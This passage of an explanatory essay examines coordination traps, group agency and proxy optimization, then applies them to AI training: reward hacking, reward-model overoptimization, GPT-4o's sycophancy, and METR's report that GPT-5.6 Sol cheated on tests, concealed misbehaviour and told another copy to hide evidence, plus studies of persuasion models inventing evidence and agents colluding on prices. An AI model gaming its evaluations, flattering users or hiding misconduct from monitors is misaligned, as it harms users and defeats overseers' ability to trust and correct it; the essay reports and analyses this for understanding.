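Members can still defeat the procedure by voting dishonestly. If the first worker pretends to think that the danger isn't serious, that condition gets only one vote and he keeps his pay rise. Critics of group agency take this seriously because predicting the result now requires knowing what the worker wants, and treating the group as a single reasoner would mislead us. But the group still ends up with a view that most of its members reject, because it has recorded that the danger isn't serious and two of the three think it is.

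Pettit does not think that a group has a consciousness of its own, and it has no senses or memory except through its members. Its beliefs are mostly yes-or-no judgments about the few things it exists to deal with. It could not exist without its members, but its conclusions can be quite different from theirs.

### A trap, a movement and a company

We can apply these standards outside a courtroom by asking whether something represents an outcome, anticipates obstacles to it, and finds another route when one is blocked.

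| | Represents an outcome | Anticipates obstacles | Finds another route |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A coordination trap** | Only the people in it do | No | No |
| **A movement without leaders** | Members do, and may disagree | Members do | Partly, as members copy what works |
| **A company with a board** | Yes, in its plans and budgets | Yes | Yes |

Each of the thousand fish farmers represents an outcome to bring about, his own income next month, but nothing represents the polluted lake in that way. Treating the trap as if it wanted a dirty lake would still produce some good predictions, such as that the farmers will ignore appeals to their conscience. But it would fail if the government announced a fine of $400 a month for farms without a filter. Something that wanted a dirty lake would try to stop or evade the fine, whereas the farmers would compare $400 with the $300 cost of a filter and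 install one, and the lake would clear. Comparing each farmer's costs predicts both this response and their earlier behaviour.

A farmer might dump his waste at night to avoid both costs, but that would be his own plan, made for his own profit, and he would be glad if the other 999 farmers obeyed the law.

A movement without leaders is harder to classify. Suppose hundreds of protesters meet in a town's main square until the police close it, and the next day they gather outside the station. Someone who treated the movement as an agent might have expected it to get round the obstacle. The protesters ended up at the station because each of them thought about where to go, messaged friends and joined the largest crowd. Similarly, List says that workers on strike act together and may share an intention, but that the individuals remain the agents.

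If the mayor offers to meet the protesters' demand in return for an end to the protests, nobody can accept on the movement's behalf, and some protesters may stay even if others go home. A movement that elects a committee, keeps a record of its positions and makes its members stick to them is starting to become a group agent, like the trade unions and political parties on Pettit's list. The word "egregore" doesn't distinguish group agents from movements that lack this organization. LessWrong's entry gives as examples both Microsoft, which can sign a contract, and "America", which could mean either a government that signs treaties or a culture that can't.

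Harbour Buses passes all three tests if it has a working board. Suppose its directors hear that the council may stop paying for punctuality and start paying for short waits. Before the council votes, they work out how much bonus they would lose, send somebody to argue against the change and draw up a new timetable in case the change passes. The directors may quarrel about this, but List argues that such disputes don't count against a group's agency as long as we still need to treat the group as an agent to explain what it does overall.

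A company can also have a proxy as its goal in this literal sense. If the board writes 95 per cent punctuality into its plans, and managers throughout the company work from them, the company aims at 95 per cent punctuality even if no director cares about it.

Real companies are agents to different degrees. *The UFAI among us*, a forum post that calls corporations AIs built from people, says that they pass information down a hierarchy well but up it badly. Harbour's drivers may have known for weeks about an obstacle that its board has never heard of. Where this happens often, an observer would do better to study the departments separately than to ask what the company believes.

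### Why replaceable people can look like a purpose

Someone who thinks that Moloch is an agent could reply that bad outcomes often persist even when someone involved leaves. If the owners of Harbour or Hill closed their company in disgust, another company would take over the routes, and its drivers would have short breaks too. We expect something with a purpose to reach the same result by many different means, which is why we say that the walker wants to reach the sea. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, uses the term "robust agent-agnostic process" for a process whose course hardly depends on who carries it out.

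The observation is correct, but it can be explained without a purpose. Suppose twenty companies could take over a vacant route, and each independently has a one in ten chance of being willing to run it with short breaks for drivers. The chance that at least one is willing is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. With five companies, it is about 41 per cent. The vacancy fills because the route makes money and there are plenty of applicants. None of them needs to want tired drivers or know how long the last company's breaks were.

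Changing the payoffs therefore distinguishes the two explanations better than removing people does. Once the town fines short breaks heavily enough, both companies restore the long one, and the trap produces no further response. Harbour's owners also have no reason to oppose the fine, since it raises their profit from 90 to 100.

Other traps have beneficiaries, who may well fight to keep them. Landowners near good schools, for example, might campaign against a law that allowed more building. But unlike a demon, they are identifiable people with interests, so a government can compensate them or other voters can outvote them.

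Selection complicates the question of agency. Suppose a town has many bus companies, and its inspectors check drivers' breaks only by looking at the timetable. One company has always listed the time its buses wait at the terminus as a break, although its drivers spend that time selling tickets. It passes every inspection, has lower costs than its rivals and grows. After some years most drivers are as tired as before, and something seems to have outwitted the inspectors, though no manager set out to evade the rule.

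Timing can help distinguish such a case from a planned response. Selection can favour a practice only once the rule is in force, and only if some company already has the practice or finds it by chance. If resistance begins while the rule is still a proposal, somebody has read the proposal and is planning a response.

### Corporations as misaligned AI

In late 2017 two science fiction writers compared corporations with the dangerous AI that some technologists feared. Chiang (2017), in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, discusses Elon Musk's hypothetical AI that destroys civilization in order to pick strawberries. Chiang says it behaves as every technology start-up would like to, growing exponentially and wiping out its competitors. He had wondered why people imagined a machine clever enough to do this but unable to ask whether it was a good idea. He answered that we already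 live among machines that lack this kind of insight, and "we just call them corporations" (quoted in Salon, 2017).

Charles Stross made a similar comparison in a talk in Leipzig that December. According to Boing Boing (2017), he called corporations "slow AIs" that show what happens when people build something to put one kind of growth ahead of every moral consideration. *Equitable Growth's Must-Read* reports that he advised economists and technologists to use the history of the corporation as their template for thinking about AI.

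List's philosophy supports part of this. He regards group agents as a special case of artificial intelligence, in which people and their rules serve as the hardware. Scott Alexander also accepts the likeness. His *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) counts corporations and future superintelligences as non-human optimizers, along with evolution and electoral politics. He notes that Facebook in a sense knows that people enjoy meaningful friendships offline, because it consists of people who know this, but it has no incentive to use the knowledge. He expects that a superintelligence would likewise understand what people value without being moved by it.

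Alexander rejects the inference that fears about AI are only fears about capitalism in disguise. Fusion power stations would resemble stars in many ways, he says, but nobody concludes from this that fusion power stations will never exist. He adds that the worry started with Bostrom, at Oxford, and Yudkowsky, not with Silicon Valley billionaires. Several readers thought Alexander had missed the point, because Chiang was warning about capitalism and had little to say about AI. If they are right, Chiang could be correct about corporations and Alexander about AI. One commenter connected the two worries, arguing that profit-seeking corporations are the most likely to build a dangerous AI.

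Yudkowsky replies to the comparison by asking which powers of a superintelligence a corporation has. It can far outdo any individual at work that many people can share, such as designing an airliner. At a task that can't be divided, it does about as well as its best employee. Before computers mastered Go, for example, a huge company would have played the game roughly as well as the strongest player on its staff. A corporation thinks no faster than the people in it and can do little to improve how they think. Those people would also object to a plan that killed them.

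AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* reaches a similar view using Bostrom's distinction between speed superintelligence, quality superintelligence, and collective superintelligence, which comes from many minds working together. Corporations come closest to the collective kind, but Bostrom reserves that label for something much more powerful than any existing group.

The comparison is therefore much better evidence about goals than about danger. Corporations show that a system can contain the knowledge of what people want and still be organized to do something else, as the hospitals with waiting-time targets were. We can learn less from them about what happens when such a system isn't made of people. List himself notes that a company's actions consist of what its members do, whereas people typically design an AI system and switch it on, and it may then act with little further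 help from them. An employee can refuse an order or warn a newspaper, and though the company may replace her, this takes time and sometimes fails.

### The uses and costs of a name

Naming and personifying a trap can help people recognize it. A manager who blames greedy rivals for her drivers' short breaks, while the rivals blame her, may stop once she thinks of them all as caught in the same trap. A name is also quicker to say than an explanation of equilibria, and easier to remember. But each of these advantages has a drawback.

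One risk of picturing a coordination trap as an enemy is that people will imagine it has intentions. They may look for people working for it among their neighbours, or assume that any reform will provoke retaliation. They may then give up on a measure, such as a fine, that would have worked within a month.

Giving a system a name can also excuse the people who made decisions. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel and nearly two hundred people died. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, but the courts held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. List and Pettit both discuss the case, and List argues that treating the company as an agent helps because a court can then punish the company itself, for example by fining it or revoking its permission to operate. This would not work for Moloch, which has no money or permission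 to operate that a court could take away.

Holding the company responsible need not excuse its members. List thinks that individuals share responsibility for what a group does if they knowingly carried it out, authorized it or designed the organization that did it. At Harbour, these would be the managers who wrote the drivers' rotas, the directors who approved them and whoever set up the company's rules. List's categories apply within a group, but similar questions arise about the council that lets bus companies compete by cutting drivers' rest. A manager has some excuse if keeping the long break would have lost the company a fifth or more of its profit. The council has less of an excuse, because it could have changed the rules for every company at once.

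The remaining problem is fatalism, which does direct harm in some traps. In the joint ticket example, Harbour and Hill would each get 120 if both installed card readers, but a company that installed them alone would fall from 100 to 80. If Harbour's managers think there is a 60 per cent chance that Hill will install the readers, they expect 104 from installing their own, so they do it. Suppose they then read that Moloch always wins, and lower their estimate to 40 per cent. They now expect only 96, so they don't install them. If Hill's managers have read the same thing, neither company installs the readers, and the result will seem to both to confirm what they read.

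Gloom of this kind does not affect the companies' choice over breaks, which does not depend on trust. But it can discourage somebody from taking the earlier step of spending an afternoon persuading the council to bring in a fine.

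## AI systems trained and judged on proxies

Developers of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, want answers that are true and useful. Like a council that can't watch every bus stop, they can't check every answer, so they rely on scores.

A new model first learns to predict text, and its developers then train it on examples of good answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, a program scores them, and the training process adjusts the model so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Developers also use scores to decide whether the finished model is good enough to release. Four kinds are common:

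| Proxy | What it records | What developers want |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward model** | Which of two answers a person would probably prefer | Answers that really are better |
| **Automatic grader** | Whether a program passes a set of tests | Software that works |
| **User feedback** | Clicks on a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button | Help that people are still glad of later |
| **Benchmark** | The share of a fixed set of problems that a model solves | Ability on problems it has never met |

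A reward model is a second AI model that stands in for human raters. Developers train it on many pairs of answers and people's choices between them, and it learns to score the preferred answer higher. It can then score far more answers than people could read. In *Elephant in the Room*, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024) tested ten reward models of the kind researchers had been using, usually without checking them first. Guessing would pick the better answer half the time. The best model did so about 80 per cent of the time on a mixed set of questions, but some barely beat guessing, and one picked the more helpful answer only 25 per cent of the time. GPT-4, another language model, had labelled which answers were better, so some of these errors may be disagreements between two models.

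Proxies can also enter through the data. Thomas and Uminsky describe a model trained on medical records to predict strokes. The records showed who had seen a doctor and been diagnosed with a stroke, rather than who had actually had one, so the model largely learned to recognize people who use a lot of health care. Its best predictors included accidental injuries and harmless breast lumps.

Researchers call it reward hacking when an AI system scores high on a reward or test in a way that defeats its purpose. One imitation of the Go-playing program AlphaGo learned to pass its turn forever.

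### How the true score rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as a language model's answers score higher on a reward model. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters and treated its scores as the true measure of quality. They used the gold model to compare 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on most of these comparisons. They then optimized answers against a proxy and checked how the gold model scored them.

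They optimized using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n sampling leaves the language model unchanged. The model writes n answers to the same prompt, and the one with the highest proxy score is selected.

To measure how far optimization had gone, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the optimized answers follow the same probabilities as the original model's and grows as they differ more. For best-of-n it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of the divergence, the true score R, measured from where it started, closely followed

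best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d).

The constant α sets how fast the true score climbs at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n gives:

| Answers to choose from | Distance d | True score |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0 | 0 |
| **10** | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| **150** | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| **1,000** | 2.43 | 0.95 |
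| **60,000** | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| **24 million** | 4.00 | 0 |

The proxy score rises with each row of the table. In the last row, the winning answer has a higher proxy score than 24 million others, but on average it is no better than the first answer the model would have written. Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then found that it also predicted the results for up to 60,000.

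If the proxy's errors had been ordinary noise, like the normal errors discussed earlier, the true score would have kept rising. Gao and colleagues think it fell mainly because optimization produced answers unlike any the proxy had learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length well after extra length stops helping. They did not test this explanation separately.

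Larger proxies and more data both raised the true score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance. A penalty for moving away from the original model, which developers often add as a safeguard, had only the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues also calculated the effect of collecting fresh ratings and training a new proxy at intervals. Under some simplifying assumptions, k rounds of reinforcement learning would end with a true score βd ln k higher than a single round covering the same total distance d.

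The gold model could not show what happens when raters' choices differ from what they want. In an earlier experiment with human raters, a robot hand learned to look as if it was grasping a ball. Gao and colleagues also warned that their curves might not hold for more capable systems, because they thought the models of 2022 were too weak to actively manipulate a proxy.

### What later research changed

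Some newer methods train directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model, and follow a similar curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these methods well when GPT-4 judged quality. Correcting for answer length did not stop the decline in quality and may have made it worse, so a preference for long answers cannot be the only cause.

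Gao and colleagues had not found a clear rule for how the amount of data affects the result, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one. Suppose the true values of possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of m randomly chosen answers is then worth at most about σ√(2 ln m) more than average. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and give no information about the rest, so no method can use them to gain more than about σ√(2 ln 2M). The gain also cannot exceed σ√(2K), where K is the limit on how far the model may move from its starting point, measured by KL divergence.

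The first limit is about 3.9σ with a thousand comparisons and about 5.4σ with a million, so collecting a thousand times as much data raises it by less than 40 per cent. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow with the logarithm of M, because slower growth wastes some of the data and faster growth risks overoptimization.

They tested the rule with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, again using a large reward model in place of people. As predicted, the best true score grew very slowly as the number of comparisons increased. The predicted square root of a logarithm explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in one main test, while a straight line explained 57 per cent. But a plain logarithm explained 99.0 per cent, and it did slightly better than the predicted formula when the smallest proxies were trained on noisy comparisons. The returns to data clearly diminish, but the exact formula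 is less certain.

Developers see the same pattern in ordinary training, according to course slides by Lambert. The reward keeps climbing and the run looks healthy, but the model's results on separate tests peak and then decline. The model typically ends up giving long, confident answers that earn high rewards without being more helpful.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive acts, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* adds that it endorsed delusional statements.

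OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on their own. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one. OpenAI thought the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

This could happen without any signal becoming less accurate. Suppose an honest reply scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. If the main signal has 80 per cent of the weight, the honest reply wins 7.4 to 6.6. If its weight falls to 60 per cent, the flattering reply wins 7.2 to 6.8, and training then makes flattery more likely.

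OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. The new model did well on automatic tests, but none of them measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave it to a small number of users, whose reactions compared favourably with those of other users. This second check had nearly the same flaw as the new training signal, since both depended on what people liked at the time. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable figures instead.

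By Sunday 27 April the model's sycophancy was plain. OpenAI changed its standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. In the longer account, it called its diagnosis an early assessment, so the thumbs-up data probably contributed but may not have been the main cause. Neither account gives a figure for how much more sycophantic the model had become.

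OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let testers' judgment block a release even when the numbers looked good. The second promise resembles the proposal to send experienced inspectors into hospitals and has the same weakness, because it works only if someone is willing to delay a popular product based on an impression.

### When cheating decides the result

Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, looked for weaknesses in the tests themselves. In June, the AI evaluation organization METR (2026) tried to estimate the model's "50% time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long a person needs, that a model completes half the time. The test consists of more than 100 programming tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

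METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

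| How METR treats the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| **As failures, its usual rule** | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| **As missing data** | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| **As successes** | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

None of the three rules is clearly right. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success treats finding the answer as equal to working it out. Leaving it out removes several of the most informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of the estimates robust. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on the long-term trend and on scores from other benchmarks that OpenAI had supplied.

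How often a model cheats also depends on how its tasks and the instructions around them are worded, so the rate is not a fixed trait of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's agreement with OpenAI required it to get the company's approval for the post, though METR said the review did not change its conclusions.

The case is close to what Gao and colleagues expected from stronger models. GPT-4o's flattering replies could have spread through training because users happened to reward them. But hiding code in one submission to learn something useful for the next takes several steps, and the first has no value without the later ones.

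### Developers as institutions

Developers are also judged by proxies, and they have trouble giving up a bad one. OpenAI released a programming benchmark called SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, and companies began reporting their scores on it whenever they announced a leading model. OpenAI also tracks this kind of ability under its framework for dangerous capabilities. It stopped using the benchmark in February 2026, and its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the benchmark as increasingly contaminated. A benchmark is contaminated when its problems or answers appear in models' training data.

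OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. It later reported that the best models' score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. It then audited this benchmark too and withdrew its recommendation because about 30 per cent of the tasks were flawed. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* explains that some were too strict, too vague or misleading. Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

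A test that rejects correct work makes a model look weaker than it is, while a solution that the model can copy makes it look stronger. If 30 per cent of the public tasks were flawed, a model that passed only the sound ones would score at most 70 per cent, so the best model, which scored 80.3 per cent, must have passed at least a third of the flawed tasks too. Honest work may have been enough to pass some of those, but we cannot tell how many from the score alone. These errors matter for safety as well as for advertising, since a company that underestimates a model's abilities may release it with too few precautions.

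The institution here is the whole AI industry, whose companies compare themselves by the same few numbers. A company that alone ignored a flawed benchmark could seem to have fallen behind, much as a law school did when it ignored the rankings. OpenAI had recommended both tests, but it did look for their faults and publish them.

### A captured institution and a trained model

Proxy capture, in which an institution follows a measure its members know is wrong, has much in common with what happens to a model trained on a proxy. But the two differ in ways that affect how much damage a bad measure does and how people can repair it.

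| | Captured institution | Model trained on a proxy |
|---|---|---|
| **Strength of search** | Staff use the tricks they can think of and are willing to try | Training strengthens any trick that scores well, whether or not anybody thought of it |
| **Speed** | Practices spread as people learn them and copy one another | One update changes the model for every user |
| **Knowledge of the gap** | Many members know that the measure is wrong | The model may or may not represent the difference |
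| **Objecting or leaving** | Staff can refuse, complain or resign | People around the model can object, but it has no members of its own |
| **Correction** | Careers and habits depend on the measure | Developers can restore an old version, but need a better proxy to train a new one |

The managers who left patients waiting in ambulances had to think of the idea and then put up with the shame, but neither of these things restrains AI training. Developers can, however, measure and limit how hard they optimize, for instance by choosing among 150 answers instead of 60,000. Hospital managers cannot easily tell their staff to pursue a target only up to the point where doing so starts to cause harm.

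The hardest difference to judge is whether a model knows about the gap between the proxy and the goal. A model could learn to flatter because flattery scored well, without representing any difference between pleasing people and helping them. This would be closer to value capture, in which people no longer see that the number has replaced their goal. METR reported, however, that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes concealed misbehaviour and reasoned about the test environment. The concealment suggests that the model represented some of its conduct as forbidden, although it might instead have learned concealment as a habit because it scored well.

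Members of an institution who know about a problem are a safeguard because there are many of them and they differ. If each of 100 employees independently has a 1 per cent chance of reporting a fault, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one will. A hundred copies of one model are not independent in this way, because they share the same training. In incidents that OpenAI described to METR, a model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of its misconduct.

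Employees of AI developers can still object, as the testers of GPT-4o did, but their employers may not listen. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say that Google, where one of them worked at the time, held up their paper on Goodhart's law because it named YouTube among the platforms that optimize for clicks or viewing time. They say some reviewers would have accepted the passage if it had named only other companies' platforms.

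A model can be far easier to correct than an institution. OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o in about a day, whereas nobody could restore the missions that law schools had given up. But a later model might go wrong in the same way unless the scoring improves too. El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out that tests on a fixed set of data cannot show how a system will behave once it starts changing its users. Restoring the old model also may not undo the effects on users, such as the loss of a job someone quit on a flattering chatbot's advice.

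### A proxy problem that may involve an agent

Unlike a coordination trap, a trained model might itself represent an outcome, anticipate obstacles to it and find another route when one is blocked.

Overoptimization can happen without any of this. In best-of-n sampling, the language model never changes and the proxy is only used to choose among its outputs, yet the true score still falls if there are enough outputs to choose from. The reward model and the training process have no goals either.

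GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden information about a test and used it. Treating the model as trying to pass the test would have predicted this behaviour fairly well, which by Dennett's standard is some evidence of agency, at least within that task. The behaviour does not show that the model has lasting goals or wants high scores for their own sake. A system trained on a proxy may end up pursuing the proxy, the intended goal, something that correlated with both during training, or no consistent goal.

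Blocking one way to cheat can help show whether a model has learned a single trick or represents passing the tests as a goal. Suppose developers fix a bug that lets a model read the secret tests. If the model had learned only that trick, it should fail or go back to doing the task honestly. If it represents passing as a goal, it may look for another bug, or behave well only where it expects to be checked.

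Better behaviour in tests can therefore be ambiguous. METR took some comfort from how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because OpenAI's monitoring caught the misbehaviour and the company reported it. OpenAI also avoids training the model on its written reasoning, so that it doesn't learn to hide its intentions there. METR said it might worry more if a future model showed far fewer problems, since that model could have learned to evade detection. An ordinary evaluation before release cannot rule this out, because it does not give outside testers the deep access to a company's internal systems that METR thinks they need.

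## Competition between AI developers and between AI users

A company that uses an AI model can train it further on a proxy of its own. A shop might train a model to write descriptions that sell, and a campaign might train one to win votes. If the shop's rivals do the same, it may face both Goodhart's Law and a coordination trap, like bus companies that compete for a contract rewarding punctuality. Developers also compete, which affects how carefully they build the models everyone else uses.

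### Models trained to win an audience

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested what happens when users train models to win. Language Log traced the paper's title to Scott Alexander's essay. The study used Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, two models that are small by current standards, with about eight billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) each. The models wrote sales pitches for electronic goods, campaign statements for candidates, and social media posts about news stories, with instructions to stay truthful.

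Another model, GPT-4o-mini, simulated the audience by playing 20 people with different biographies. For each product, candidate or story, the model in training wrote two versions, and the 20 simulated readers commented on both and chose one. The first training method, rejection fine-tuning, trained the model to imitate the version that most readers preferred. The second, text feedback, also trained it to predict the readers' comments.

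El and Zou then had GPT-4o look for harmful content in the models' output for 1,024 new items per job. These are the percentages it flagged:

| Behaviour | Model | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Misrepresentation in sales** | Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
| | Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| **Disinformation in elections** | Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 |
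| | Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| **Populism in elections** | Qwen | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 |
| | Llama | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| **Disinformation on social media** | Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
| | Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
| **Encouragement of unsafe acts on social media** | Qwen | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 |
| | Llama | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

The paper's most quoted figure, a 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation on social media, is for Qwen. Its rate rose from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent, or from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. In one example, a news article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing and the trained model wrote 80. But Llama's disinformation fell by more than a quarter under text feedback, even though its posts became more popular.

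Some of the other percentages are based on very few cases. Rejection fine-tuning increased Qwen's misrepresentation by 57 per cent, but that is about five more pitches containing misrepresentation, and its pitches hardly sold any better.

The abstract also combines results from different training runs. It pairs a 6.3 per cent increase in sales with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but the sales figure comes from rejection fine-tuning, which raised misrepresentation by only 5.7 per cent, and the deception figure comes from text feedback. The 4.9 per cent gain in votes is for Llama, but the rises of 22.3 per cent in disinformation and 12.5 per cent in populism paired with it are for Qwen. The gains in sales and votes are percentage points above an even split, so the 6.3 per cent increase in sales means that the trained Llama's pitches won 56.3 per cent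 of comparisons with the untrained model's. The abstract for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, repeats the figures from October 2025.

In one of two checks added in the current version of the paper, real people compared Llama's sales descriptions from before and after text feedback. They chose the trained model's in 520 of 925 cases (56.2 per cent), close to the simulated result. People therefore found the trained model's descriptions more appealing, but dishonesty can explain little of this. Misrepresentation rose by about a third of a percentage point while the win rate rose by about six points, so even if every extra misrepresentation had turned a loss into a win, it would account for roughly a twentieth of the gain.

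The other check described audience members by demographic traits such as age, sex, education and income instead of by biography. Misrepresentation and populism again rose, by an average of 18 and 19 per cent respectively. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly. El and Zou conclude that the effect depends on the behaviour and the audience.

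### Whether rivalry was to blame

El and Zou attribute these changes to competition, but their design cannot separate the effect of competition from the effect of training on a proxy. They use best-of-two sampling and then train the model on the winning pitch, with the preferences of 20 simulated readers as the proxy. Both pitches come from the same model. No other seller improves its pitches in response, and no seller goes out of business, so a monopolist that wanted livelier advertisements could use the same procedure.

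A fairer test would train one model on readers' ratings of a single pitch, train another against a rival that keeps improving, and give both the same amount of optimization. Nobody seems to have done this, but *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) comes close to the first half. Its model plays a prosecutor in historical trials at the Old Bailey, London's criminal court. The model has a fixed list of evidence and three messages to persuade a simulated juror to convict, and there is no defence lawyer. Its reward is how far the juror's belief in conviction moves, plus a small bonus for using the right format.

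The smaller of the two main models at first raised a stubborn juror's probability of conviction from 10 per cent to an average of 59 per cent. After 100 steps of training, it raised it to 96 per cent. Over the same training, invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The models also got worse at recognizing their own inventions as false, so some of the fabrication may not have been deliberate. A model can therefore learn to mislead people even without a rival.

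Competition matters more when somebody tries to fix this. Wei and colleagues added a penalty for each kind of misaligned tactic, such as inventing evidence or pressuring the juror. This cut these tactics by more than half, but it left the models much less persuasive than they would have been without it. A seller with no rivals could accept that loss, but one who expects rivals to leave the penalty out has the same reason to do so as Harbour Buses has to cut its drivers' breaks.

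In another study, the models competed against real rivals but were not trained during the experiment. Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, studied 2,583 emails between AI agents that ran competing vending-machine businesses for a simulated year. Across 20 simulations with 13 leading models, they classed 12.6 per cent of the emails as misaligned, although the agents' instructions did not mention deception or collusion. About two-thirds of the misaligned emails contained claims that the simulation's records contradicted. Many of these claims may have been mistakes, since the agents seldom checked a fact just before stating it, and summaries of their reasoning rarely confirmed an intention to deceive.

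An agent that had recently received a misaligned email from a rival had 1.65 times the odds of sending one back. Agents that were short of stock also sent more misaligned emails, though this result was weaker when other AI models classified the emails. Neither falling revenue nor a model's general ability made a detectable difference. Li and colleagues did not measure how often the same models would mislead suppliers in a market without rivals, so they cannot tell how much of the problem competition caused.

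About a fifth of the misaligned emails involved collusion. In one, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 suggested to a rival that they both charge $2.50 for snacks and $3.00 for water. Fixing prices lets competitors escape a prisoner's dilemma, but their customers pay more.

### Selection among AI systems

Misleading behaviour can also spread without anyone training for it, if systems that mislead get more customers. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Dan Hendrycks argues that AI development meets the three requirements for natural selection. AI systems differ from one another, developers base new ones on old ones, and the systems that do best in the market or on the battlefield spread furthest. Companies that hand more decisions to fast agents with few ethical constraints should then outgrow more cautious rivals. Hendrycks expects this to produce AI systems that deceive people,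 seek power and preserve themselves, even if most developers don't want this. The process could be quick, because a company can copy a successful AI agent in minutes.

*Evolving Deception (2026)* provides some experimental support. Agents that evolved solely to win a competitive game drifted towards deception without being told to deceive. Agents could also evolve to win with less deception, but they needed more forceful rhetoric, and their skills carried over less well to new situations.

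The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that AI development looks more like domestication than like evolution in the wild. People selected which dogs bred, and many wanted obedient ones. Customers and developers can likewise choose obedient AI systems, even in a ruthless market. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems that reproduced without human supervision would be dangerous.

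Their reply works only for traits that the person choosing can see. A shopkeeper who compares two AI sales agents by their monthly takings may unknowingly pick the one that invents product features. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o, but the model had first passed a test in which users preferred it. Selection by people therefore protects less against deception than against faults that anyone would notice.

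### A race in which caution costs speed

AI developers must choose between taking precautions and finishing first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice as a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ (mu), and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

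A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e stands for enmity. Enmity ranges from 0, when the teams don't care who wins, to 1, when each team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e to it. But the team would have won with probability 1/n anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

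s × e/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

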